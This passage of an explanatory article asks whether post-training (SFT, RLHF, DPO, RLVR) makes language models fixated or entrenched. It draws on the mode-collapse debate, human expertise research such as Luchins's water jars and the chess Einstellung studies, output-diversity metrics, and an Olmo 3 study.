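# Does post-training make language models entrenched problem solvers?

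## What post-training does and what the claim of entrenchment says

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word in trillions of words of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. It turns the base model into something people can use, such as a chatbot, a coding agent, or a "reasoning model" that writes pages of working before it answers.

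Post-training also tends to make a model's answers to the same question more alike. Since 2022, some researchers and heavy users have suspected that the effect extends beyond style, and that a post-trained model keeps to familiar approaches to a problem, as an experienced human specialist may. Psychologists who study expertise call this entrenchment, meaning high stability in how a solver represents and approaches problems in a domain. The suspicion combines several claims, and separating them requires some knowledge of how a model arrives at an answer and how training changes that process.

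### Probabilities, sampling and temperature

Models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token i in its vocabulary, the network computes a score uᵢ, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore draw different words early on and end in quite different answers.

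A whole answer therefore has a probability too, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probability of an approach to a problem is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that use it. Most of the dispute over entrenchment concerns the probabilities of approaches, which researchers cannot read directly from the network and have to estimate by sampling many answers.

Temperature, written τ, is a setting the user can change when sampling. The sampler divides every score by τ before softmax. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. Temperature raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/τ, so it never changes the order of the candidates. If one token leads another by 99 to 1, a temperature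 of 2 cuts the lead to about 10 to 1, but it also raises the probability of the many nonsensical tokens in the vocabulary.

### One problem through three kinds of training

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo 3 models, asks in his textbook for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. Most people would list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 and add them up to get 77. Another method is to add the ten odd numbers below 20 to get 100, subtract 1, 9 and 15 because they are not prime, and add 2. Suppose a base model uses the first method correctly in 30% of its samples, uses the second correctly in 10%, and makes a mistake or never attempts the question in the other 60% (these figures are invented).

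Non-attempts are common in base models. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, Lambert prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It answers George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which was post-trained from that base, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate chosen example answers. As in pretraining, the objective is to raise the probability of each token in the example, given the tokens before it. If every example about primes lists and adds, listing gains probability and the subtraction route tends to lose it, because the probabilities must sum to one. The examples omit subtraction, but nothing in the procedure marks it as wrong, and a set that included both routes could have kept both.

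Preference training uses judgments of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to these judgments. This is a second network that gives each answer a score r. They model the probability that answer A beats answer B as σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The language model then generates answers, and training adjusts it to maximise the average score minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective directly from the judged pairs, without a separate reward model. In the primes example, a judge might compare two correct answers, a tidy list and a terse subtraction, and pick the list because it is easier to follow. Training then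 makes the model less likely to use the subtraction route.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the model's final number with 77 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a loop in which the model samples several answers to each question and training moves it towards the correct ones. RLVR can repeat this hundreds or thousands of times on the same data, compared with one or two passes in ordinary fine-tuning. Both routes to 77 receive the full reward. If training only removed wrong answers, the invented 30% and 10% would become 75% and 25%. Real algorithms need not preserve that ratio, because a route that doesn't appear in a batch of samples receives no reward in that round.

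The mix of these methods has changed a good deal. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT on about 10,000 example answers and 100,000 preference judgments, then used reinforcement learning against the reward model. By 2025, developers were putting much more of their computing into RLVR, often with the KL penalty switched off. Lambert's *Lecture 5* describes how the field then moved quickly to agents that use tools over many steps. A 2022 finding about "post-training" is therefore about a rather different procedure from the one used for a 2026 model.

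### Where the suspicion came from

The discussion began with the phrase "mode collapse", borrowed from image generators that end up producing only a few kinds of picture. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher janus, compared text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model that OpenAI then offered to developers, with the older base model davinci. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied that there was no one answer, often assigning more than 99% probability to each successive token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

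Janus tested the obvious explanation, that tuning had acted like a lower temperature, by raising the temperature. At 1.4 the output changed little, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent while the stock answer still dominated. Janus also rewrote sentences in the middle of an answer and had the model continue from there. The continuation usually fit the edit for a while and then drifted back to the original ending, sometimes word for word.

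The post's title originally included "due to RLHF", but janus later added a prominent correction that OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples, without reinforcement learning. A March 2023 reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and did not find the fixed answer of 97. It also found that, across several prompts, the base model was not consistently more varied.

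One commenter objected that the reply measured the wrong thing, the spread of probability over the next token. A model can have many likely options for each word and still end every story the same way. The example came from janus's post, where Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, recalled a model that his team had accidentally trained too hard towards positive sentiment. Its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. The objection seems right, so the reply undercut the evidence about random numbers but did not settle whether RLHF makes content more uniform.

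But users kept noticing the sameness. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a summary on the writer Gwern's website, suggests, plausibly, that developers did little about it because tuning improves the single answer a user sees, and the loss of variety shows up only when someone reads many answers side by side.

With the turn to RLVR, the worry shifted from style to problem solving. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) describes models that, when rewarded only for accuracy, converge on narrow behaviour and gradually stop trying alternative strategies. The best-known version of this worry comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*. To explain why models that do brilliantly on tests can alternate between the same two bugs when asked to fix a program, he suggested that reinforcement learning may make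 them "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and later has a less impressive career than a classmate who practised for 100.

Sutskever gave two explanations and called single-mindedness the more whimsical one. The other was that companies choose training tasks that resemble the tests. His example of the student also illustrates poor transfer from one kind of work to another, which is different from overlooking a better method for the current problem.

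### The five premises

Stated in full, the claim that post-training makes models entrenched needs five premises.

1. Post-training narrows output: a model's answers to the same prompt differ less from one another than they did before.
2. The narrowing removes good solutions as well as errors.
3. The removed approaches are hard to recover, whether by new prompts, different sampling or further training.
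4. The model stays with a familiar approach when a better one is available. Psychologists call this fixation.
5. The model therefore finds fewer new approaches.

None of these guarantees the next. In the idealised RLVR run on the primes, the wrong 60% disappears and the two correct routes keep their three-to-one ratio, so output narrows a great deal without losing any good solution. In real cases, some of the lost variety is among correct answers, and how much depends on the task. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that 83% of the loss in variety persisted among correct answers on an instruction-following test, against under 10% on one programming test.

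Good answers can also become rare without becoming hard to reach. Any integer from 0 to 100 is as good a random number as 97, so text-davinci-002 had lost good answers. Yet when janus presented the request as a Python session, the same model spread its answers fairly evenly, and more evenly than davinci did on that prompt. *The base model lens* similarly notes that chat models do badly when asked for one random number and better when asked for a hundred random digits. Recovering answers this way depends on the user knowing what to ask for. "Solve it without listing the primes" may well bring back the subtraction route, but only someone who suspects there is another route would think to type it.

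Now suppose that no prompt brings back the subtraction route. The model still adds the primes below 20 correctly to get 77, and listing them is a sensible method. Fixation can occur only on a problem where the familiar method is worse than another, such as adding all the odd numbers below 2,000. Listing them takes a thousand terms, while squaring 1,000 gives the answer at once.

Fixation also requires that the better method be available to the model. A fixated model can produce the shortcut but does not use it, like the people in Abraham Luchins's water-jar experiments who overlooked a short method just after practising a long one. A model that cannot produce the shortcut under any conditions lacks the ability, so a complete and permanent loss would, strictly speaking, be evidence against fixation on that problem.

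A fixated model may still be good at finding new things. Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute, uses "transformative generalization" to mean leaving a familiar approach for an unconventional one that works better, such as replacing exhaustive enumeration with a clever counting trick. A post-trained model might do this in a smaller share of its attempts than the base model and still produce more finished discoveries, because it can finish a long argument where the base model breaks down halfway.

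Reinforcement learning does not inherently rule out discovery either. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) points to agents that mastered Atari games starting from random play, and to AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at board games using new strategies. But those systems had exploration bonuses or endless self-play, and the paper argues that reinforcement learning on language models has so far mostly sharpened abilities the base model already had.

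The fifth premise does not specify what "fewer" is compared with. Researchers can test whether a post-trained model finds fewer new approaches than its base model. People who worry about entrenchment mean something closer to fewer than an equally capable model that had kept its variety, which is much harder to test because someone has to build that model first.

### Why the base model has to be in the experiment

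The premises about fixation and discovery could also be true for reasons unrelated to post-training. For example, schoolbooks answer questions about sums of primes by listing and adding, and a base model trained on thousands of such answers may do the same nearly every time. A post-trained model's habit can be attributed to post-training only if the base model, or an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training), shows less of it on the same test.

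In the mode-collapse episode, Janus was struck that text-davinci-002, continuing a story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, kept having the narrator walk out. The 2023 reply tested the same story on davinci, and someone left in six of the first ten completions. The test was weak because it used a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model repeat itself, but it still showed that the walkout was not a clear sign of tuning.

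Davinci was also the wrong model to compare with. Commenters pointed out that text-davinci-002 descended from code-davinci-002, and the reply's main comparison was redone. Another commenter soon reported that OpenAI was withdrawing code-davinci-002 and apparently would not offer the base version of GPT-4 either. Without access to a model's base version, outsiders can show that the model is repetitive or fixated, but not that post-training made it so.

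Open models allow a proper test if the comparisons are made carefully. Karouzos and colleagues used Olmo 3, for which Ai2 released the base model, a checkpoint after every later stage, and versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base. They sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although 1.0 is recommended for the base model, so that the effect of different settings would not be mistaken for an effect of training. They also measured variety among correct answers separately, so that a base model's errors and non-attempts would not count as variety. However, the fine-tuned chat version of Olmo 3 starts from the fine-tuned reasoning version, so comparing the chat model with the base shows the combined effects of both rounds of training.

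## Entrenchment in human experts

Psychologists have induced fixation in the laboratory since 1942, when Abraham Luchins published his experiments with imaginary water jars, in which volunteers practised a method for only a few minutes. Later researchers studied chess masters, bridge players and baseball fans, whose habits had formed over years. This work is the main reason to expect that heavy training might make a solver rigid. But some of the best of it suggests the opposite, because the strongest chess players fixated least.

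### The water-jar experiments

Luchins gave people three jars of fixed capacity and an amount of water to measure out. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, first published in 2014, works through two of his problems. In one, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour 21 units from it into the first jar, then fill the smallest jar from it twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After volunteers had solved five problems in a row with this method, Luchins gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The same method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but filling the first jar and pouring off 3 units is quicker.

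*Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that over 80% of the volunteers missed the short method. Luchins then set a problem that only the short method could solve. In such a problem, the jars might hold 28, 76 and 3 units, with a target of 25. The recipe gives 42, but 28 − 3 gives 25. Of the volunteers, 64% failed, and many said the problem was impossible. In a control group that had skipped the five practice problems, 5% failed.

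The 80% figure is limited evidence of fixation, because people with a method that works have little reason to search for another, and using it takes only a few extra seconds. The gap between 64% and 5% is much better evidence, because the recipe fails on that problem and people still overlook a single subtraction. The control group makes the result convincing, since it shows that the subtraction was easy for people who had not practised the recipe.

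Psychologists have repeated the result many times with various kinds of puzzle. But a mental set does not affect every problem that follows it. *Investigating the effect of mental set on insight problem solving* (2008) found that practice on ordinary problems had no effect on later insight problems, which people solve by seeing them in a new way. Practice on insight problems helped with some later insight problems and hindered others.

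Five practice problems are too few to make someone an expert, and a habit formed in a few minutes is more like what a language model picks up from examples in its prompt than what it learns in training. The chess experiments are more useful for understanding the effects of long training.

### Chess masters and the smothered mate

Chess is useful for this research because serious players have a numerical rating, on a scale with an average of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200. Psychologists can therefore express how much a familiar idea harms a player's performance as a loss of playing strength.

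Pertti Saariluoma ran the first of these experiments in 1990. He gave 12 players four problems that they could solve with smothered mate, a well-known sequence in which a player sacrifices the queen to lure an enemy piece onto the king's only escape square. The next problem allowed smothered mate and also two shorter wins. Ten of the 12 players missed both. Saariluoma then had half of the players practise one of the shorter wins and half the other. When the players saw the problem again, each group found the win it had just practised and overlooked the other.

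In a further experiment, Saariluoma compared two matched groups of six players. The first group saw positions with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. They chose the familiar solution 67% of the time and the best one 11% of the time. For the second group, he moved one piece in each position so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and they chose the best one 69% of the time. Players at this level could therefore find the best solution, but the experiment had weaknesses. Saariluoma told players to find mate as fast as they could, which discouraged a second look, and few of them were strong. He also didn't check whether the players who missed the best solution could find it once the familiar one was gone.

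Bilalić and colleagues designed their experiments to fix these problems. They showed 34 experts, from Candidate Masters up to Grand Masters, a position with a smothered mate in five moves and a less familiar mate in three. They asked the experts to find the shortest win while thinking aloud, with no time limit. Anyone who missed the three-move mate then saw the same position with one black bishop moved, which ruled out the smothered mate but not the shorter one. Another 24 players, of average strength or somewhat better, saw only this second version.

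| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the short mate with the familiar one present | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 5.5 | 100% | not needed |
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

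With the smothered mate on the board, Masters did about as well as Class B players did without it, and International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it. Both gaps are three standard deviations, or 600 rating points, and a player rated that far below an opponent has almost no chance of winning a game. Candidate Masters with the smothered mate on the board also matched average players without it, but both groups scored zero, so the match is little evidence of the size of the gap.

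A second experiment supports the estimate, using four ordinary tactical positions, new experts and the more natural instruction to find the best move. With the familiar move available, the top group (International and Grand Masters together) found the best move 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. Players three standard deviations below each group scored 91%, 66% and 47% in positions altered to remove the familiar move. Every expert who had missed a best move found it in the altered position.

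Twelve other strong players saw both solutions to the smothered-mate problem and overestimated how many of their peers would find the shorter one. They guessed 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters, but the actual figures were 18% and 0%.

### Why stronger players fixated less

In both experiments, higher-rated players were more likely to find the best move even though a familiar one was available. A drop of 100 rating points cut the odds of finding it by a factor of 3.67 in the first experiment and 1.82 in the second. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that greater expertise is the way to avoid inflexibility.

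A sceptic could say that the Grand Masters never had to resist anything, because the best move was familiar to them too. There is something to this. In the second experiment, the top group saw the best move immediately in half of all cases, against 9% for Candidate Masters. But the pattern survives without those cases. When players in the top group did not see the best move at once, they still found it 11 times out of 12, while Masters found it in 13 of 24 cases and Candidate Masters in 11 of 32. (These counts leave out one problem, on which nobody saw the best move at once.)

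Effort does not explain the difference either. In the smothered-mate experiment, everyone saw the familiar mate first and then looked for a shorter one. The Grand Masters found it after a median of 7 seconds, while those who failed looked for 8 or 9 seconds before giving up. Bilalić and colleagues think the stronger players had stored the rarer pattern more securely, so it came to mind in those few seconds. On this view, flexibility depends largely on knowing the alternatives well, so training that covers many methods should reduce fixation, but rehearsing one method may not.

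Difficulty matters as well as skill. The second experiment included a fifth, easier problem, which every expert solved even though the familiar move was available, compared with fewer than half of the average players. Whether a player fixates seems to depend on how hard the better move is for that player to find.

In a third experiment, twelve specialists in one opening saw three positions in turn. A standard plan works in the first. In the second, a bishop stands on a different square and the plan fails, as specialists know. In the third, the bishop is still on that square, but a knight has also moved and the plan works again. Most players considered the plan and rejected it, apparently because the bishop was still there. Four of the five Grand Masters found the right move, and none of the seven other players did. A learned exception to the usual method held back the players who missed it,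 so an expert can fixate on a reason for avoiding an approach as well as on the approach itself.

These comparisons are all between different people, each at one point in their career. They cannot show that a player fixated less as their rating rose, because players who become Grand Masters may have been unusually flexible from the start. The familiar mate made masters perform far below their own ability, but no worse than less skilled players on the same problem. Bilalić and colleagues also showed the smothered-mate position to some players weaker than Candidate Masters, and all of them missed the shorter win.

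### How a first idea holds attention

In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) recorded chess players' eye movements as they searched for a win. None of the Candidate Masters who saw the smothered-mate position found the shorter win. They said they were looking for one, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate. A matched group, who saw a version without the smothered mate, looked at both sets of squares at first and moved to those important for the shorter win shortly before announcing the answer. Scientific American reports that one player who had failed, after learning that the short win had been there all along, insisted that it must have been a different position.

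*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) explains this as a loop. Familiar features of the position activate a schema, which is stored knowledge of how to handle such positions. The schema directs the player's attention to the features that matter for its solution. The player then notices mostly things that fit the schema, which makes it look right and keeps it active. The player is unaware of this and sincerely reports searching with an open mind.

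The effect also lasted after the familiar solution was removed. Experts who had first worked on the position with the smothered mate took 78 seconds to find the short win in a second version without that mate. Comparable experts who saw only the second version took 37 seconds.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013) ran an independent test in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracking the eye movements of 17 experts and 17 unrated club players. In one problem, the familiar move was good but second best. Eight players in each group chose it and kept looking at that part of the board throughout. The other nine experts, who found the best move, gradually looked elsewhere. In three other problems, the familiar move was a blunder. No expert played it, most of the club players avoided it too, and both groups shifted their gaze away from it.

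Sheridan and Reingold suggest that the blunders gave players feedback, because a move that loses a piece prompts another look and a move that improves the position does not. Only one problem had a second-best familiar move, and every player saw it before the blunders, so some of the contrast may come from that particular position. Interviews also showed that two of the eight experts and four of the eight novices who chose the second-best move wrongly believed it was checkmate. Those players had misjudged the familiar move, rather than judging it correctly and looking no further.

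One tactical problem in *Inflexibility of Experts* further limits the conclusion. Its familiar move loses the game by force, yet only 13% of Candidate Masters found the best move, and even the top group did worse than on the other problems. Strong players can stick with a familiar move even when it is disastrous, presumably because they don't see the refutation and so get no useful feedback from it.

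Gaze is also an imperfect guide to thought. In Sheridan and Reingold's study, the experts who found the best move still glanced back often at the familiar corner, and their comments suggest that some were working out how the new move would affect the pieces there. Someone measuring only total looking time would have counted these glances as fixation.

Something similar may happen in medicine. Radiologists who find one abnormality in an X-ray often miss a second one, even though they readily see it when it appears alone. Sheridan and Reingold mention biased attention as one possible cause and note that the mechanism is disputed.

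Researchers also disagree about why the familiar solution comes to mind first. One family of theories holds that each success strengthens the rule that produced it, and the strongest rule is applied next time. This accounts for the Candidate Masters quite well, but it has trouble explaining the Grand Masters who saw the rarer, better move before the common one, since the common move should have succeeded more often in the past. Bilalić and colleagues prefer a theory in which experts store very large numbers of finely distinguished patterns, so that a small detail of the position can call up an unusual move. The difference matters for language models because reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever earned a reward. How much fixation this causes should depend on how finely the network distinguishes between kinds of problems.

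### Changed rules and misleading knowledge

The best-known evidence that expertise can hurt performance comes from bridge. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg (1989) had experts and novices play against a computer under altered rules. Changes to the game's deep structure bothered the experts more than the novices, while changes to its appearance bothered them less. Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, gives a new bidding procedure as the example of a deep change. The experts still outplayed the novices in the modified game.

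A larger drop does not by itself show rigidity, because a player with more knowledge has more to lose when a rule change makes much of it useless, even if that player adapts well. Showing that old habits got in the way would require finding that experts do worse than novices or take longer to learn the new rules from the same starting point. Bilalić and colleagues object more broadly that bridge with new rules is a new game, in which bridge experts are no longer experts.

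Some studies did find that experts performed worse than novices. Wiley cites a study in which accountants read a tax rule that disallowed some standard deductions, and the experts were less likely than novices to apply it. She also cites waitresses and bartenders who did poorly at judging how the surface of water lies in a tilted glass. That second result is doubtful, because a better-controlled replication in 1997 found that people with more experience handling liquids did better.

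In *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving* (Wiley, 1997), 24 students tried to find a word that forms a familiar phrase with each of three others. For "plate", "broken" and "rest", the answer is "home", which is easier for baseball fans to find because they know the term "home plate". Wiley then changed the last word to "shot". Now "home" no longer works and the answer is "glass", but a fan has probably already thought of "home". Students who knew a lot about baseball solved 15% of these misleading puzzles, while those who knew little solved 40%. Both groups solved half of the puzzles unrelated to baseball.

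This is a true reversal, because the more knowledgeable group did worse on the same problems. But the groups were small, and the "high knowledge" students were not very expert, since a score of 15 out of 45 on a baseball quiz was enough to qualify. The problems were also word puzzles that Wiley had designed so that baseball knowledge would mislead. The result shows that knowledge can narrow a person's search when it suggests wrong answers, but not how often this happens in a person's own field.

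In a second experiment, with 40 people, Wiley tested whether a mental set that comes from knowledge behaves differently from one that an experimenter has just induced. Half of the participants did a memory task that brought the wrong answers to mind. Among people who knew little about baseball, the task lowered success on the misleading puzzles from 46% to 32%. It did not hurt the knowledgeable group (27% without the task, 36% with it), presumably because they thought of the wrong answers anyway.

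Everyone then tried the puzzles again, either immediately or after a break spent on other tasks. People with little baseball knowledge improved more after a break, while people with a lot improved more without one. Wiley's explanation is that a recently planted idea fades with time, but an expert's knowledge reactivates the wrong answer whenever the problem reappears. The idea is attractive, but the evidence is thin because each combination of conditions had only five people. Also, one of the largest drops after a break came on the neutral puzzles, where baseball knowledge should have made no difference.

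General ability does not reliably protect people from entrenchment either. People with more working-memory capacity, meaning they can hold and manipulate more information at once, can carry out more complicated strategies. This can keep them working on the wrong strategy when a problem calls for insight (DeCaro, Van Stockum and Wieth, 2017). So the benefit that chess players seem to get from knowing more good moves may not extend to every kind of skill.

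### Dane's theory of cognitive entrenchment

The term "entrenchment" comes from *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (Dane, 2010), which uses "cognitive entrenchment" to mean stability in a person's schemas for a domain. Entrenchment is a lasting condition of a person's knowledge, whereas fixation is something a person does on a particular problem. Entrenchment might cause fixation, slower adaptation to new rules and a shortage of new ideas. But fixation in an experiment is not enough to show entrenchment, because it can also occur without stable knowledge. Luchins's volunteers fixated after only five problems, with no time to build such knowledge.

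Dane argues that expertise tends to bring entrenchment but doesn't have to, and proposes that experts' task environment and where they direct their attention affect how entrenched they become. Experts whose work keeps changing have to keep revising what they know, so their schemas should stay looser than those of experts who see the same kind of case every day. On attention, the Law Department Management Blog applies the idea to experienced lawyers and passes on the advice to attend to tasks outside one's own field as well as inside it.

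The environment condition may help explain why chess masters look so flexible. Bilalić and colleagues concede that chess may be a poor place to look for rigid experts, because players constantly meet new positions, unlike a musician who repeats the same notes. But they note that typists can stop within a couple of keystrokes of an error, and that table-tennis players can adjust the bat during the last 150 milliseconds of the ball's flight. These examples show experts controlling a practised action, whereas Dane's theory is about finding a better method.

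Dane's 2010 paper makes a theoretical argument and reports no experiment. His later work on trial lawyers, *Things Seen and Unseen*, identifies breadth of attention and the ability to integrate what one notices as valuable in a fast-changing job. It develops the theory further, but whether lawyers with broader attention fixate less remains open. Stability also has benefits. Pope's *How dynamic environments shape cognitive flexibility* treats flexibility as having drawbacks and being worthwhile only under some combinations of change and predictability.

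The link between entrenchment and creativity is weaker still. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn observed that the inventors of new paradigms were almost always very young or new to the field. Bilalić and colleagues take the opposite view, that creativity comes from expertise, because people have to master what is known before they can add to it. The chess experiments can't show which view is right, because the better move was always one that the players could already find. The experiments therefore measured whether people used what they knew, not whether they could invent something.

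### Predictions for language models

Three predictions follow from this work, and researchers can test each of them on a model before and after post-training.

If a model is fixated, removing the familiar solution should restore its performance. In the water-jar problem, changing one jar is enough to do this. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, both the long recipe and the short method work. If the 49-unit jar is replaced with a 50-unit jar, the recipe gives 21, while the short method still gives 20. A model that usually misses the short method in the first version but usually finds it in the second is behaving like the Candidate Masters. If it misses the method in both versions, it probably lacks it. The prompt should ask for the shortest solution, as the chess experiment did, because otherwise the long recipe is also a correct answer to the first version. The numbers should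 also be new, because Luchins's problems are famous and a model may have memorised the answers.

The chess results also suggest that more skilful solvers fixate less, provided they can find the better method when nothing distracts them. Post-training usually makes models better at mathematics and programming, so on this evidence it should reduce fixation there, contrary to the claim that it entrenches models. Dane's theory suggests that training increases fixation when it repeats a narrow, unchanging set of tasks, as RLVR can. The overall effect may depend on whether training teaches a model more good methods or mainly has it practise one.

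The bridge experiment leads to a third prediction, that changes to deep rules will hurt a heavily trained model's performance more than changes to appearance. In chess, altering how the knight moves would change a deep rule, while renaming the pieces would change only appearance. As with the bridge result, the size of the drop is hard to interpret because a model that starts higher can fall further. A post-trained model that falls from 90% to 60% has lost more than a base model that falls from 50% to 45%, but it is still ahead. Better evidence of entrenchment would be a post-trained model that falls below its own base model, or that keeps applying the old rule after the prompt has stated the new one.

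The comparison with human experts is weak partly because it isn't clear which phase of training corresponds to becoming an expert. Much of a model's expertise, and perhaps much of its fixation, may come from pretraining. Post-training might then be more like a short course in how to present answers, or like years of drill on one kind of exam, depending on how developers do it.

The attention mechanism may not carry over to language models at all, because a chess player can look at only a few squares at a time, while a language model processes the whole prompt at once. Language models have a component called attention, which controls how much each token draws on the others, but the shared name is not evidence that it works like human attention. The text a model writes as it works may be a closer parallel. The first steps of a familiar method stay in the model's input and may make it less likely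 to switch methods, which would be a kind of self-reinforcing loop.

Fixation also means something slightly different for a model. A person meets a problem once and can't forget having seen it, which is why the experts needed 78 seconds after exposure to the smothered mate. A model can attempt the same problem a thousand times with no memory of earlier attempts, so its fixation is a rate across samples. A model that finds the better method once in 50 tries would look fixated to someone who asked only once, but capable to someone who could run it 50 times and check the answers.

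## Output diversity before and after post-training

Researchers measure a model's output diversity by sampling several answers to the same prompt and scoring how much they differ. Post-training can raise one kind of diversity and lower another in the same set of answers, so the result depends on the measure.

### Measuring how much answers differ

Researchers usually measure lexical diversity, or variety of wording, by counting distinct n-grams (runs of n tokens). A plain ratio of distinct to total n-grams penalizes long answers because they repeat common phrases. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) corrects for this by dividing the number of distinct n-grams, U, by the expected number of distinct items in T random draws from a vocabulary of V items: U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T)).

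Semantic diversity measures how much a set of answers varies in meaning. An embedding model converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Semantic diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers.

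Logical diversity depends on whether the answers agree. A classifier scores the similarity of two answers as the probability that one implies the other minus the probability that they contradict each other. Logical diversity is again 1 minus the average similarity. It is near 0 when the answers imply one another, near 1 when they are unrelated, and above 1 when they tend to contradict one another.

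The Vendi score converts the similarities between answers into an effective number of distinct answers. For K answers, it equals exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the K-by-K cosine similarity matrix divided by K. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen answers with zero similarity to one another score 16. Two answers with a similarity of 0.7 give eigenvalues of 0.85 and 0.15, so they count as about 1.5 answers.

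Vendi scores are more useful for comparing models than for saying how many ideas a model had, because answers with different ideas can still score as similar. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity between 0.70 and 0.72. If sixteen answers each had a different idea and every pair had a similarity of 0.7, the Vendi score would be only about 3.9. The exact figure depends on the embedding model.

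### Three short proofs

For problem solving, the interesting kind of variety is in methods. Here are three proofs that n² + n is even for every whole number n:

- **Factoring:** "Either n or n + 1 is even, so their product, n² + n, is even."
- **Parity:** "Either n and n² are both even or both are odd, so their sum, n² + n, is even."
- **Factoring, reworded:** "Factor the expression. Of any two neighbouring integers, 2 divides one, and hence divides what you get by multiplying them."

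A good measure would count the factoring and parity proofs as different and the two factoring proofs as the same. If each formula counts as one word, the original factoring proof has ten distinct words. Eight of them also appear in the parity proof, and none appear in the reworded factoring proof. A lexical measure therefore gets both comparisons wrong. The table gives the likely result for each measure, but nobody has run this test.

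| Measure | Factoring against parity (different methods) | Factoring in two wordings (same method) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Nearly the same | Very different |
| Semantic | Probably similar, since topic and wording match | Somewhat different, since the wording changes |
| Logical | Little difference, since the proofs agree | Little difference |
| Vendi score | Follows the semantic measure | Follows the semantic measure |

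The semantic measure is the best of these for most purposes, but wording affects it too. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant that compared automatic measures with human judgments. Embedding similarity was the best automatic measure of variety in content, though worse than human raters. It did less well on texts chosen so that differences in form didn't indicate differences in content. The Vendi score uses the same similarities, so its agreement with the semantic measure is not independent confirmation.

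Logical diversity correctly treats a reworded proof as the same proof, but only because the two versions don't contradict each other. Two correct proofs of the same statement never do, even when their methods differ, so the measure is useless for telling those methods apart. It is more informative for opinions or stories.

There are other ways to measure the diversity of programs. One compares syntax trees, which record a program's structure and can ignore variable names. Another runs the programs on the same inputs and treats them as equivalent if every output matches. This works well when the request leaves the program's purpose open. But when a problem has one right output for each input, all correct programs count as the same, even if one adds the first thousand odd numbers and another squares 1,000.

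### The Olmo 3 study

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity in 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Their 15 tasks covered summarisation, programming, reasoning, instruction following, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. They used about 500 prompts for most tasks and sampled 16 answers to each prompt.

Three training routes start from the same base model. The Think route produces a reasoning model through SFT on about 2.3 million worked examples from two other models, followed by DPO and RLVR. The Instruct route takes the Think model after SFT and fine-tunes it again on about 2.2 million examples without written reasoning, drawn from a wider range of sources, then applies DPO and RLVR. The RL-Zero route applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, and Ai2 released six versions with different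 rewards or lengths of training.

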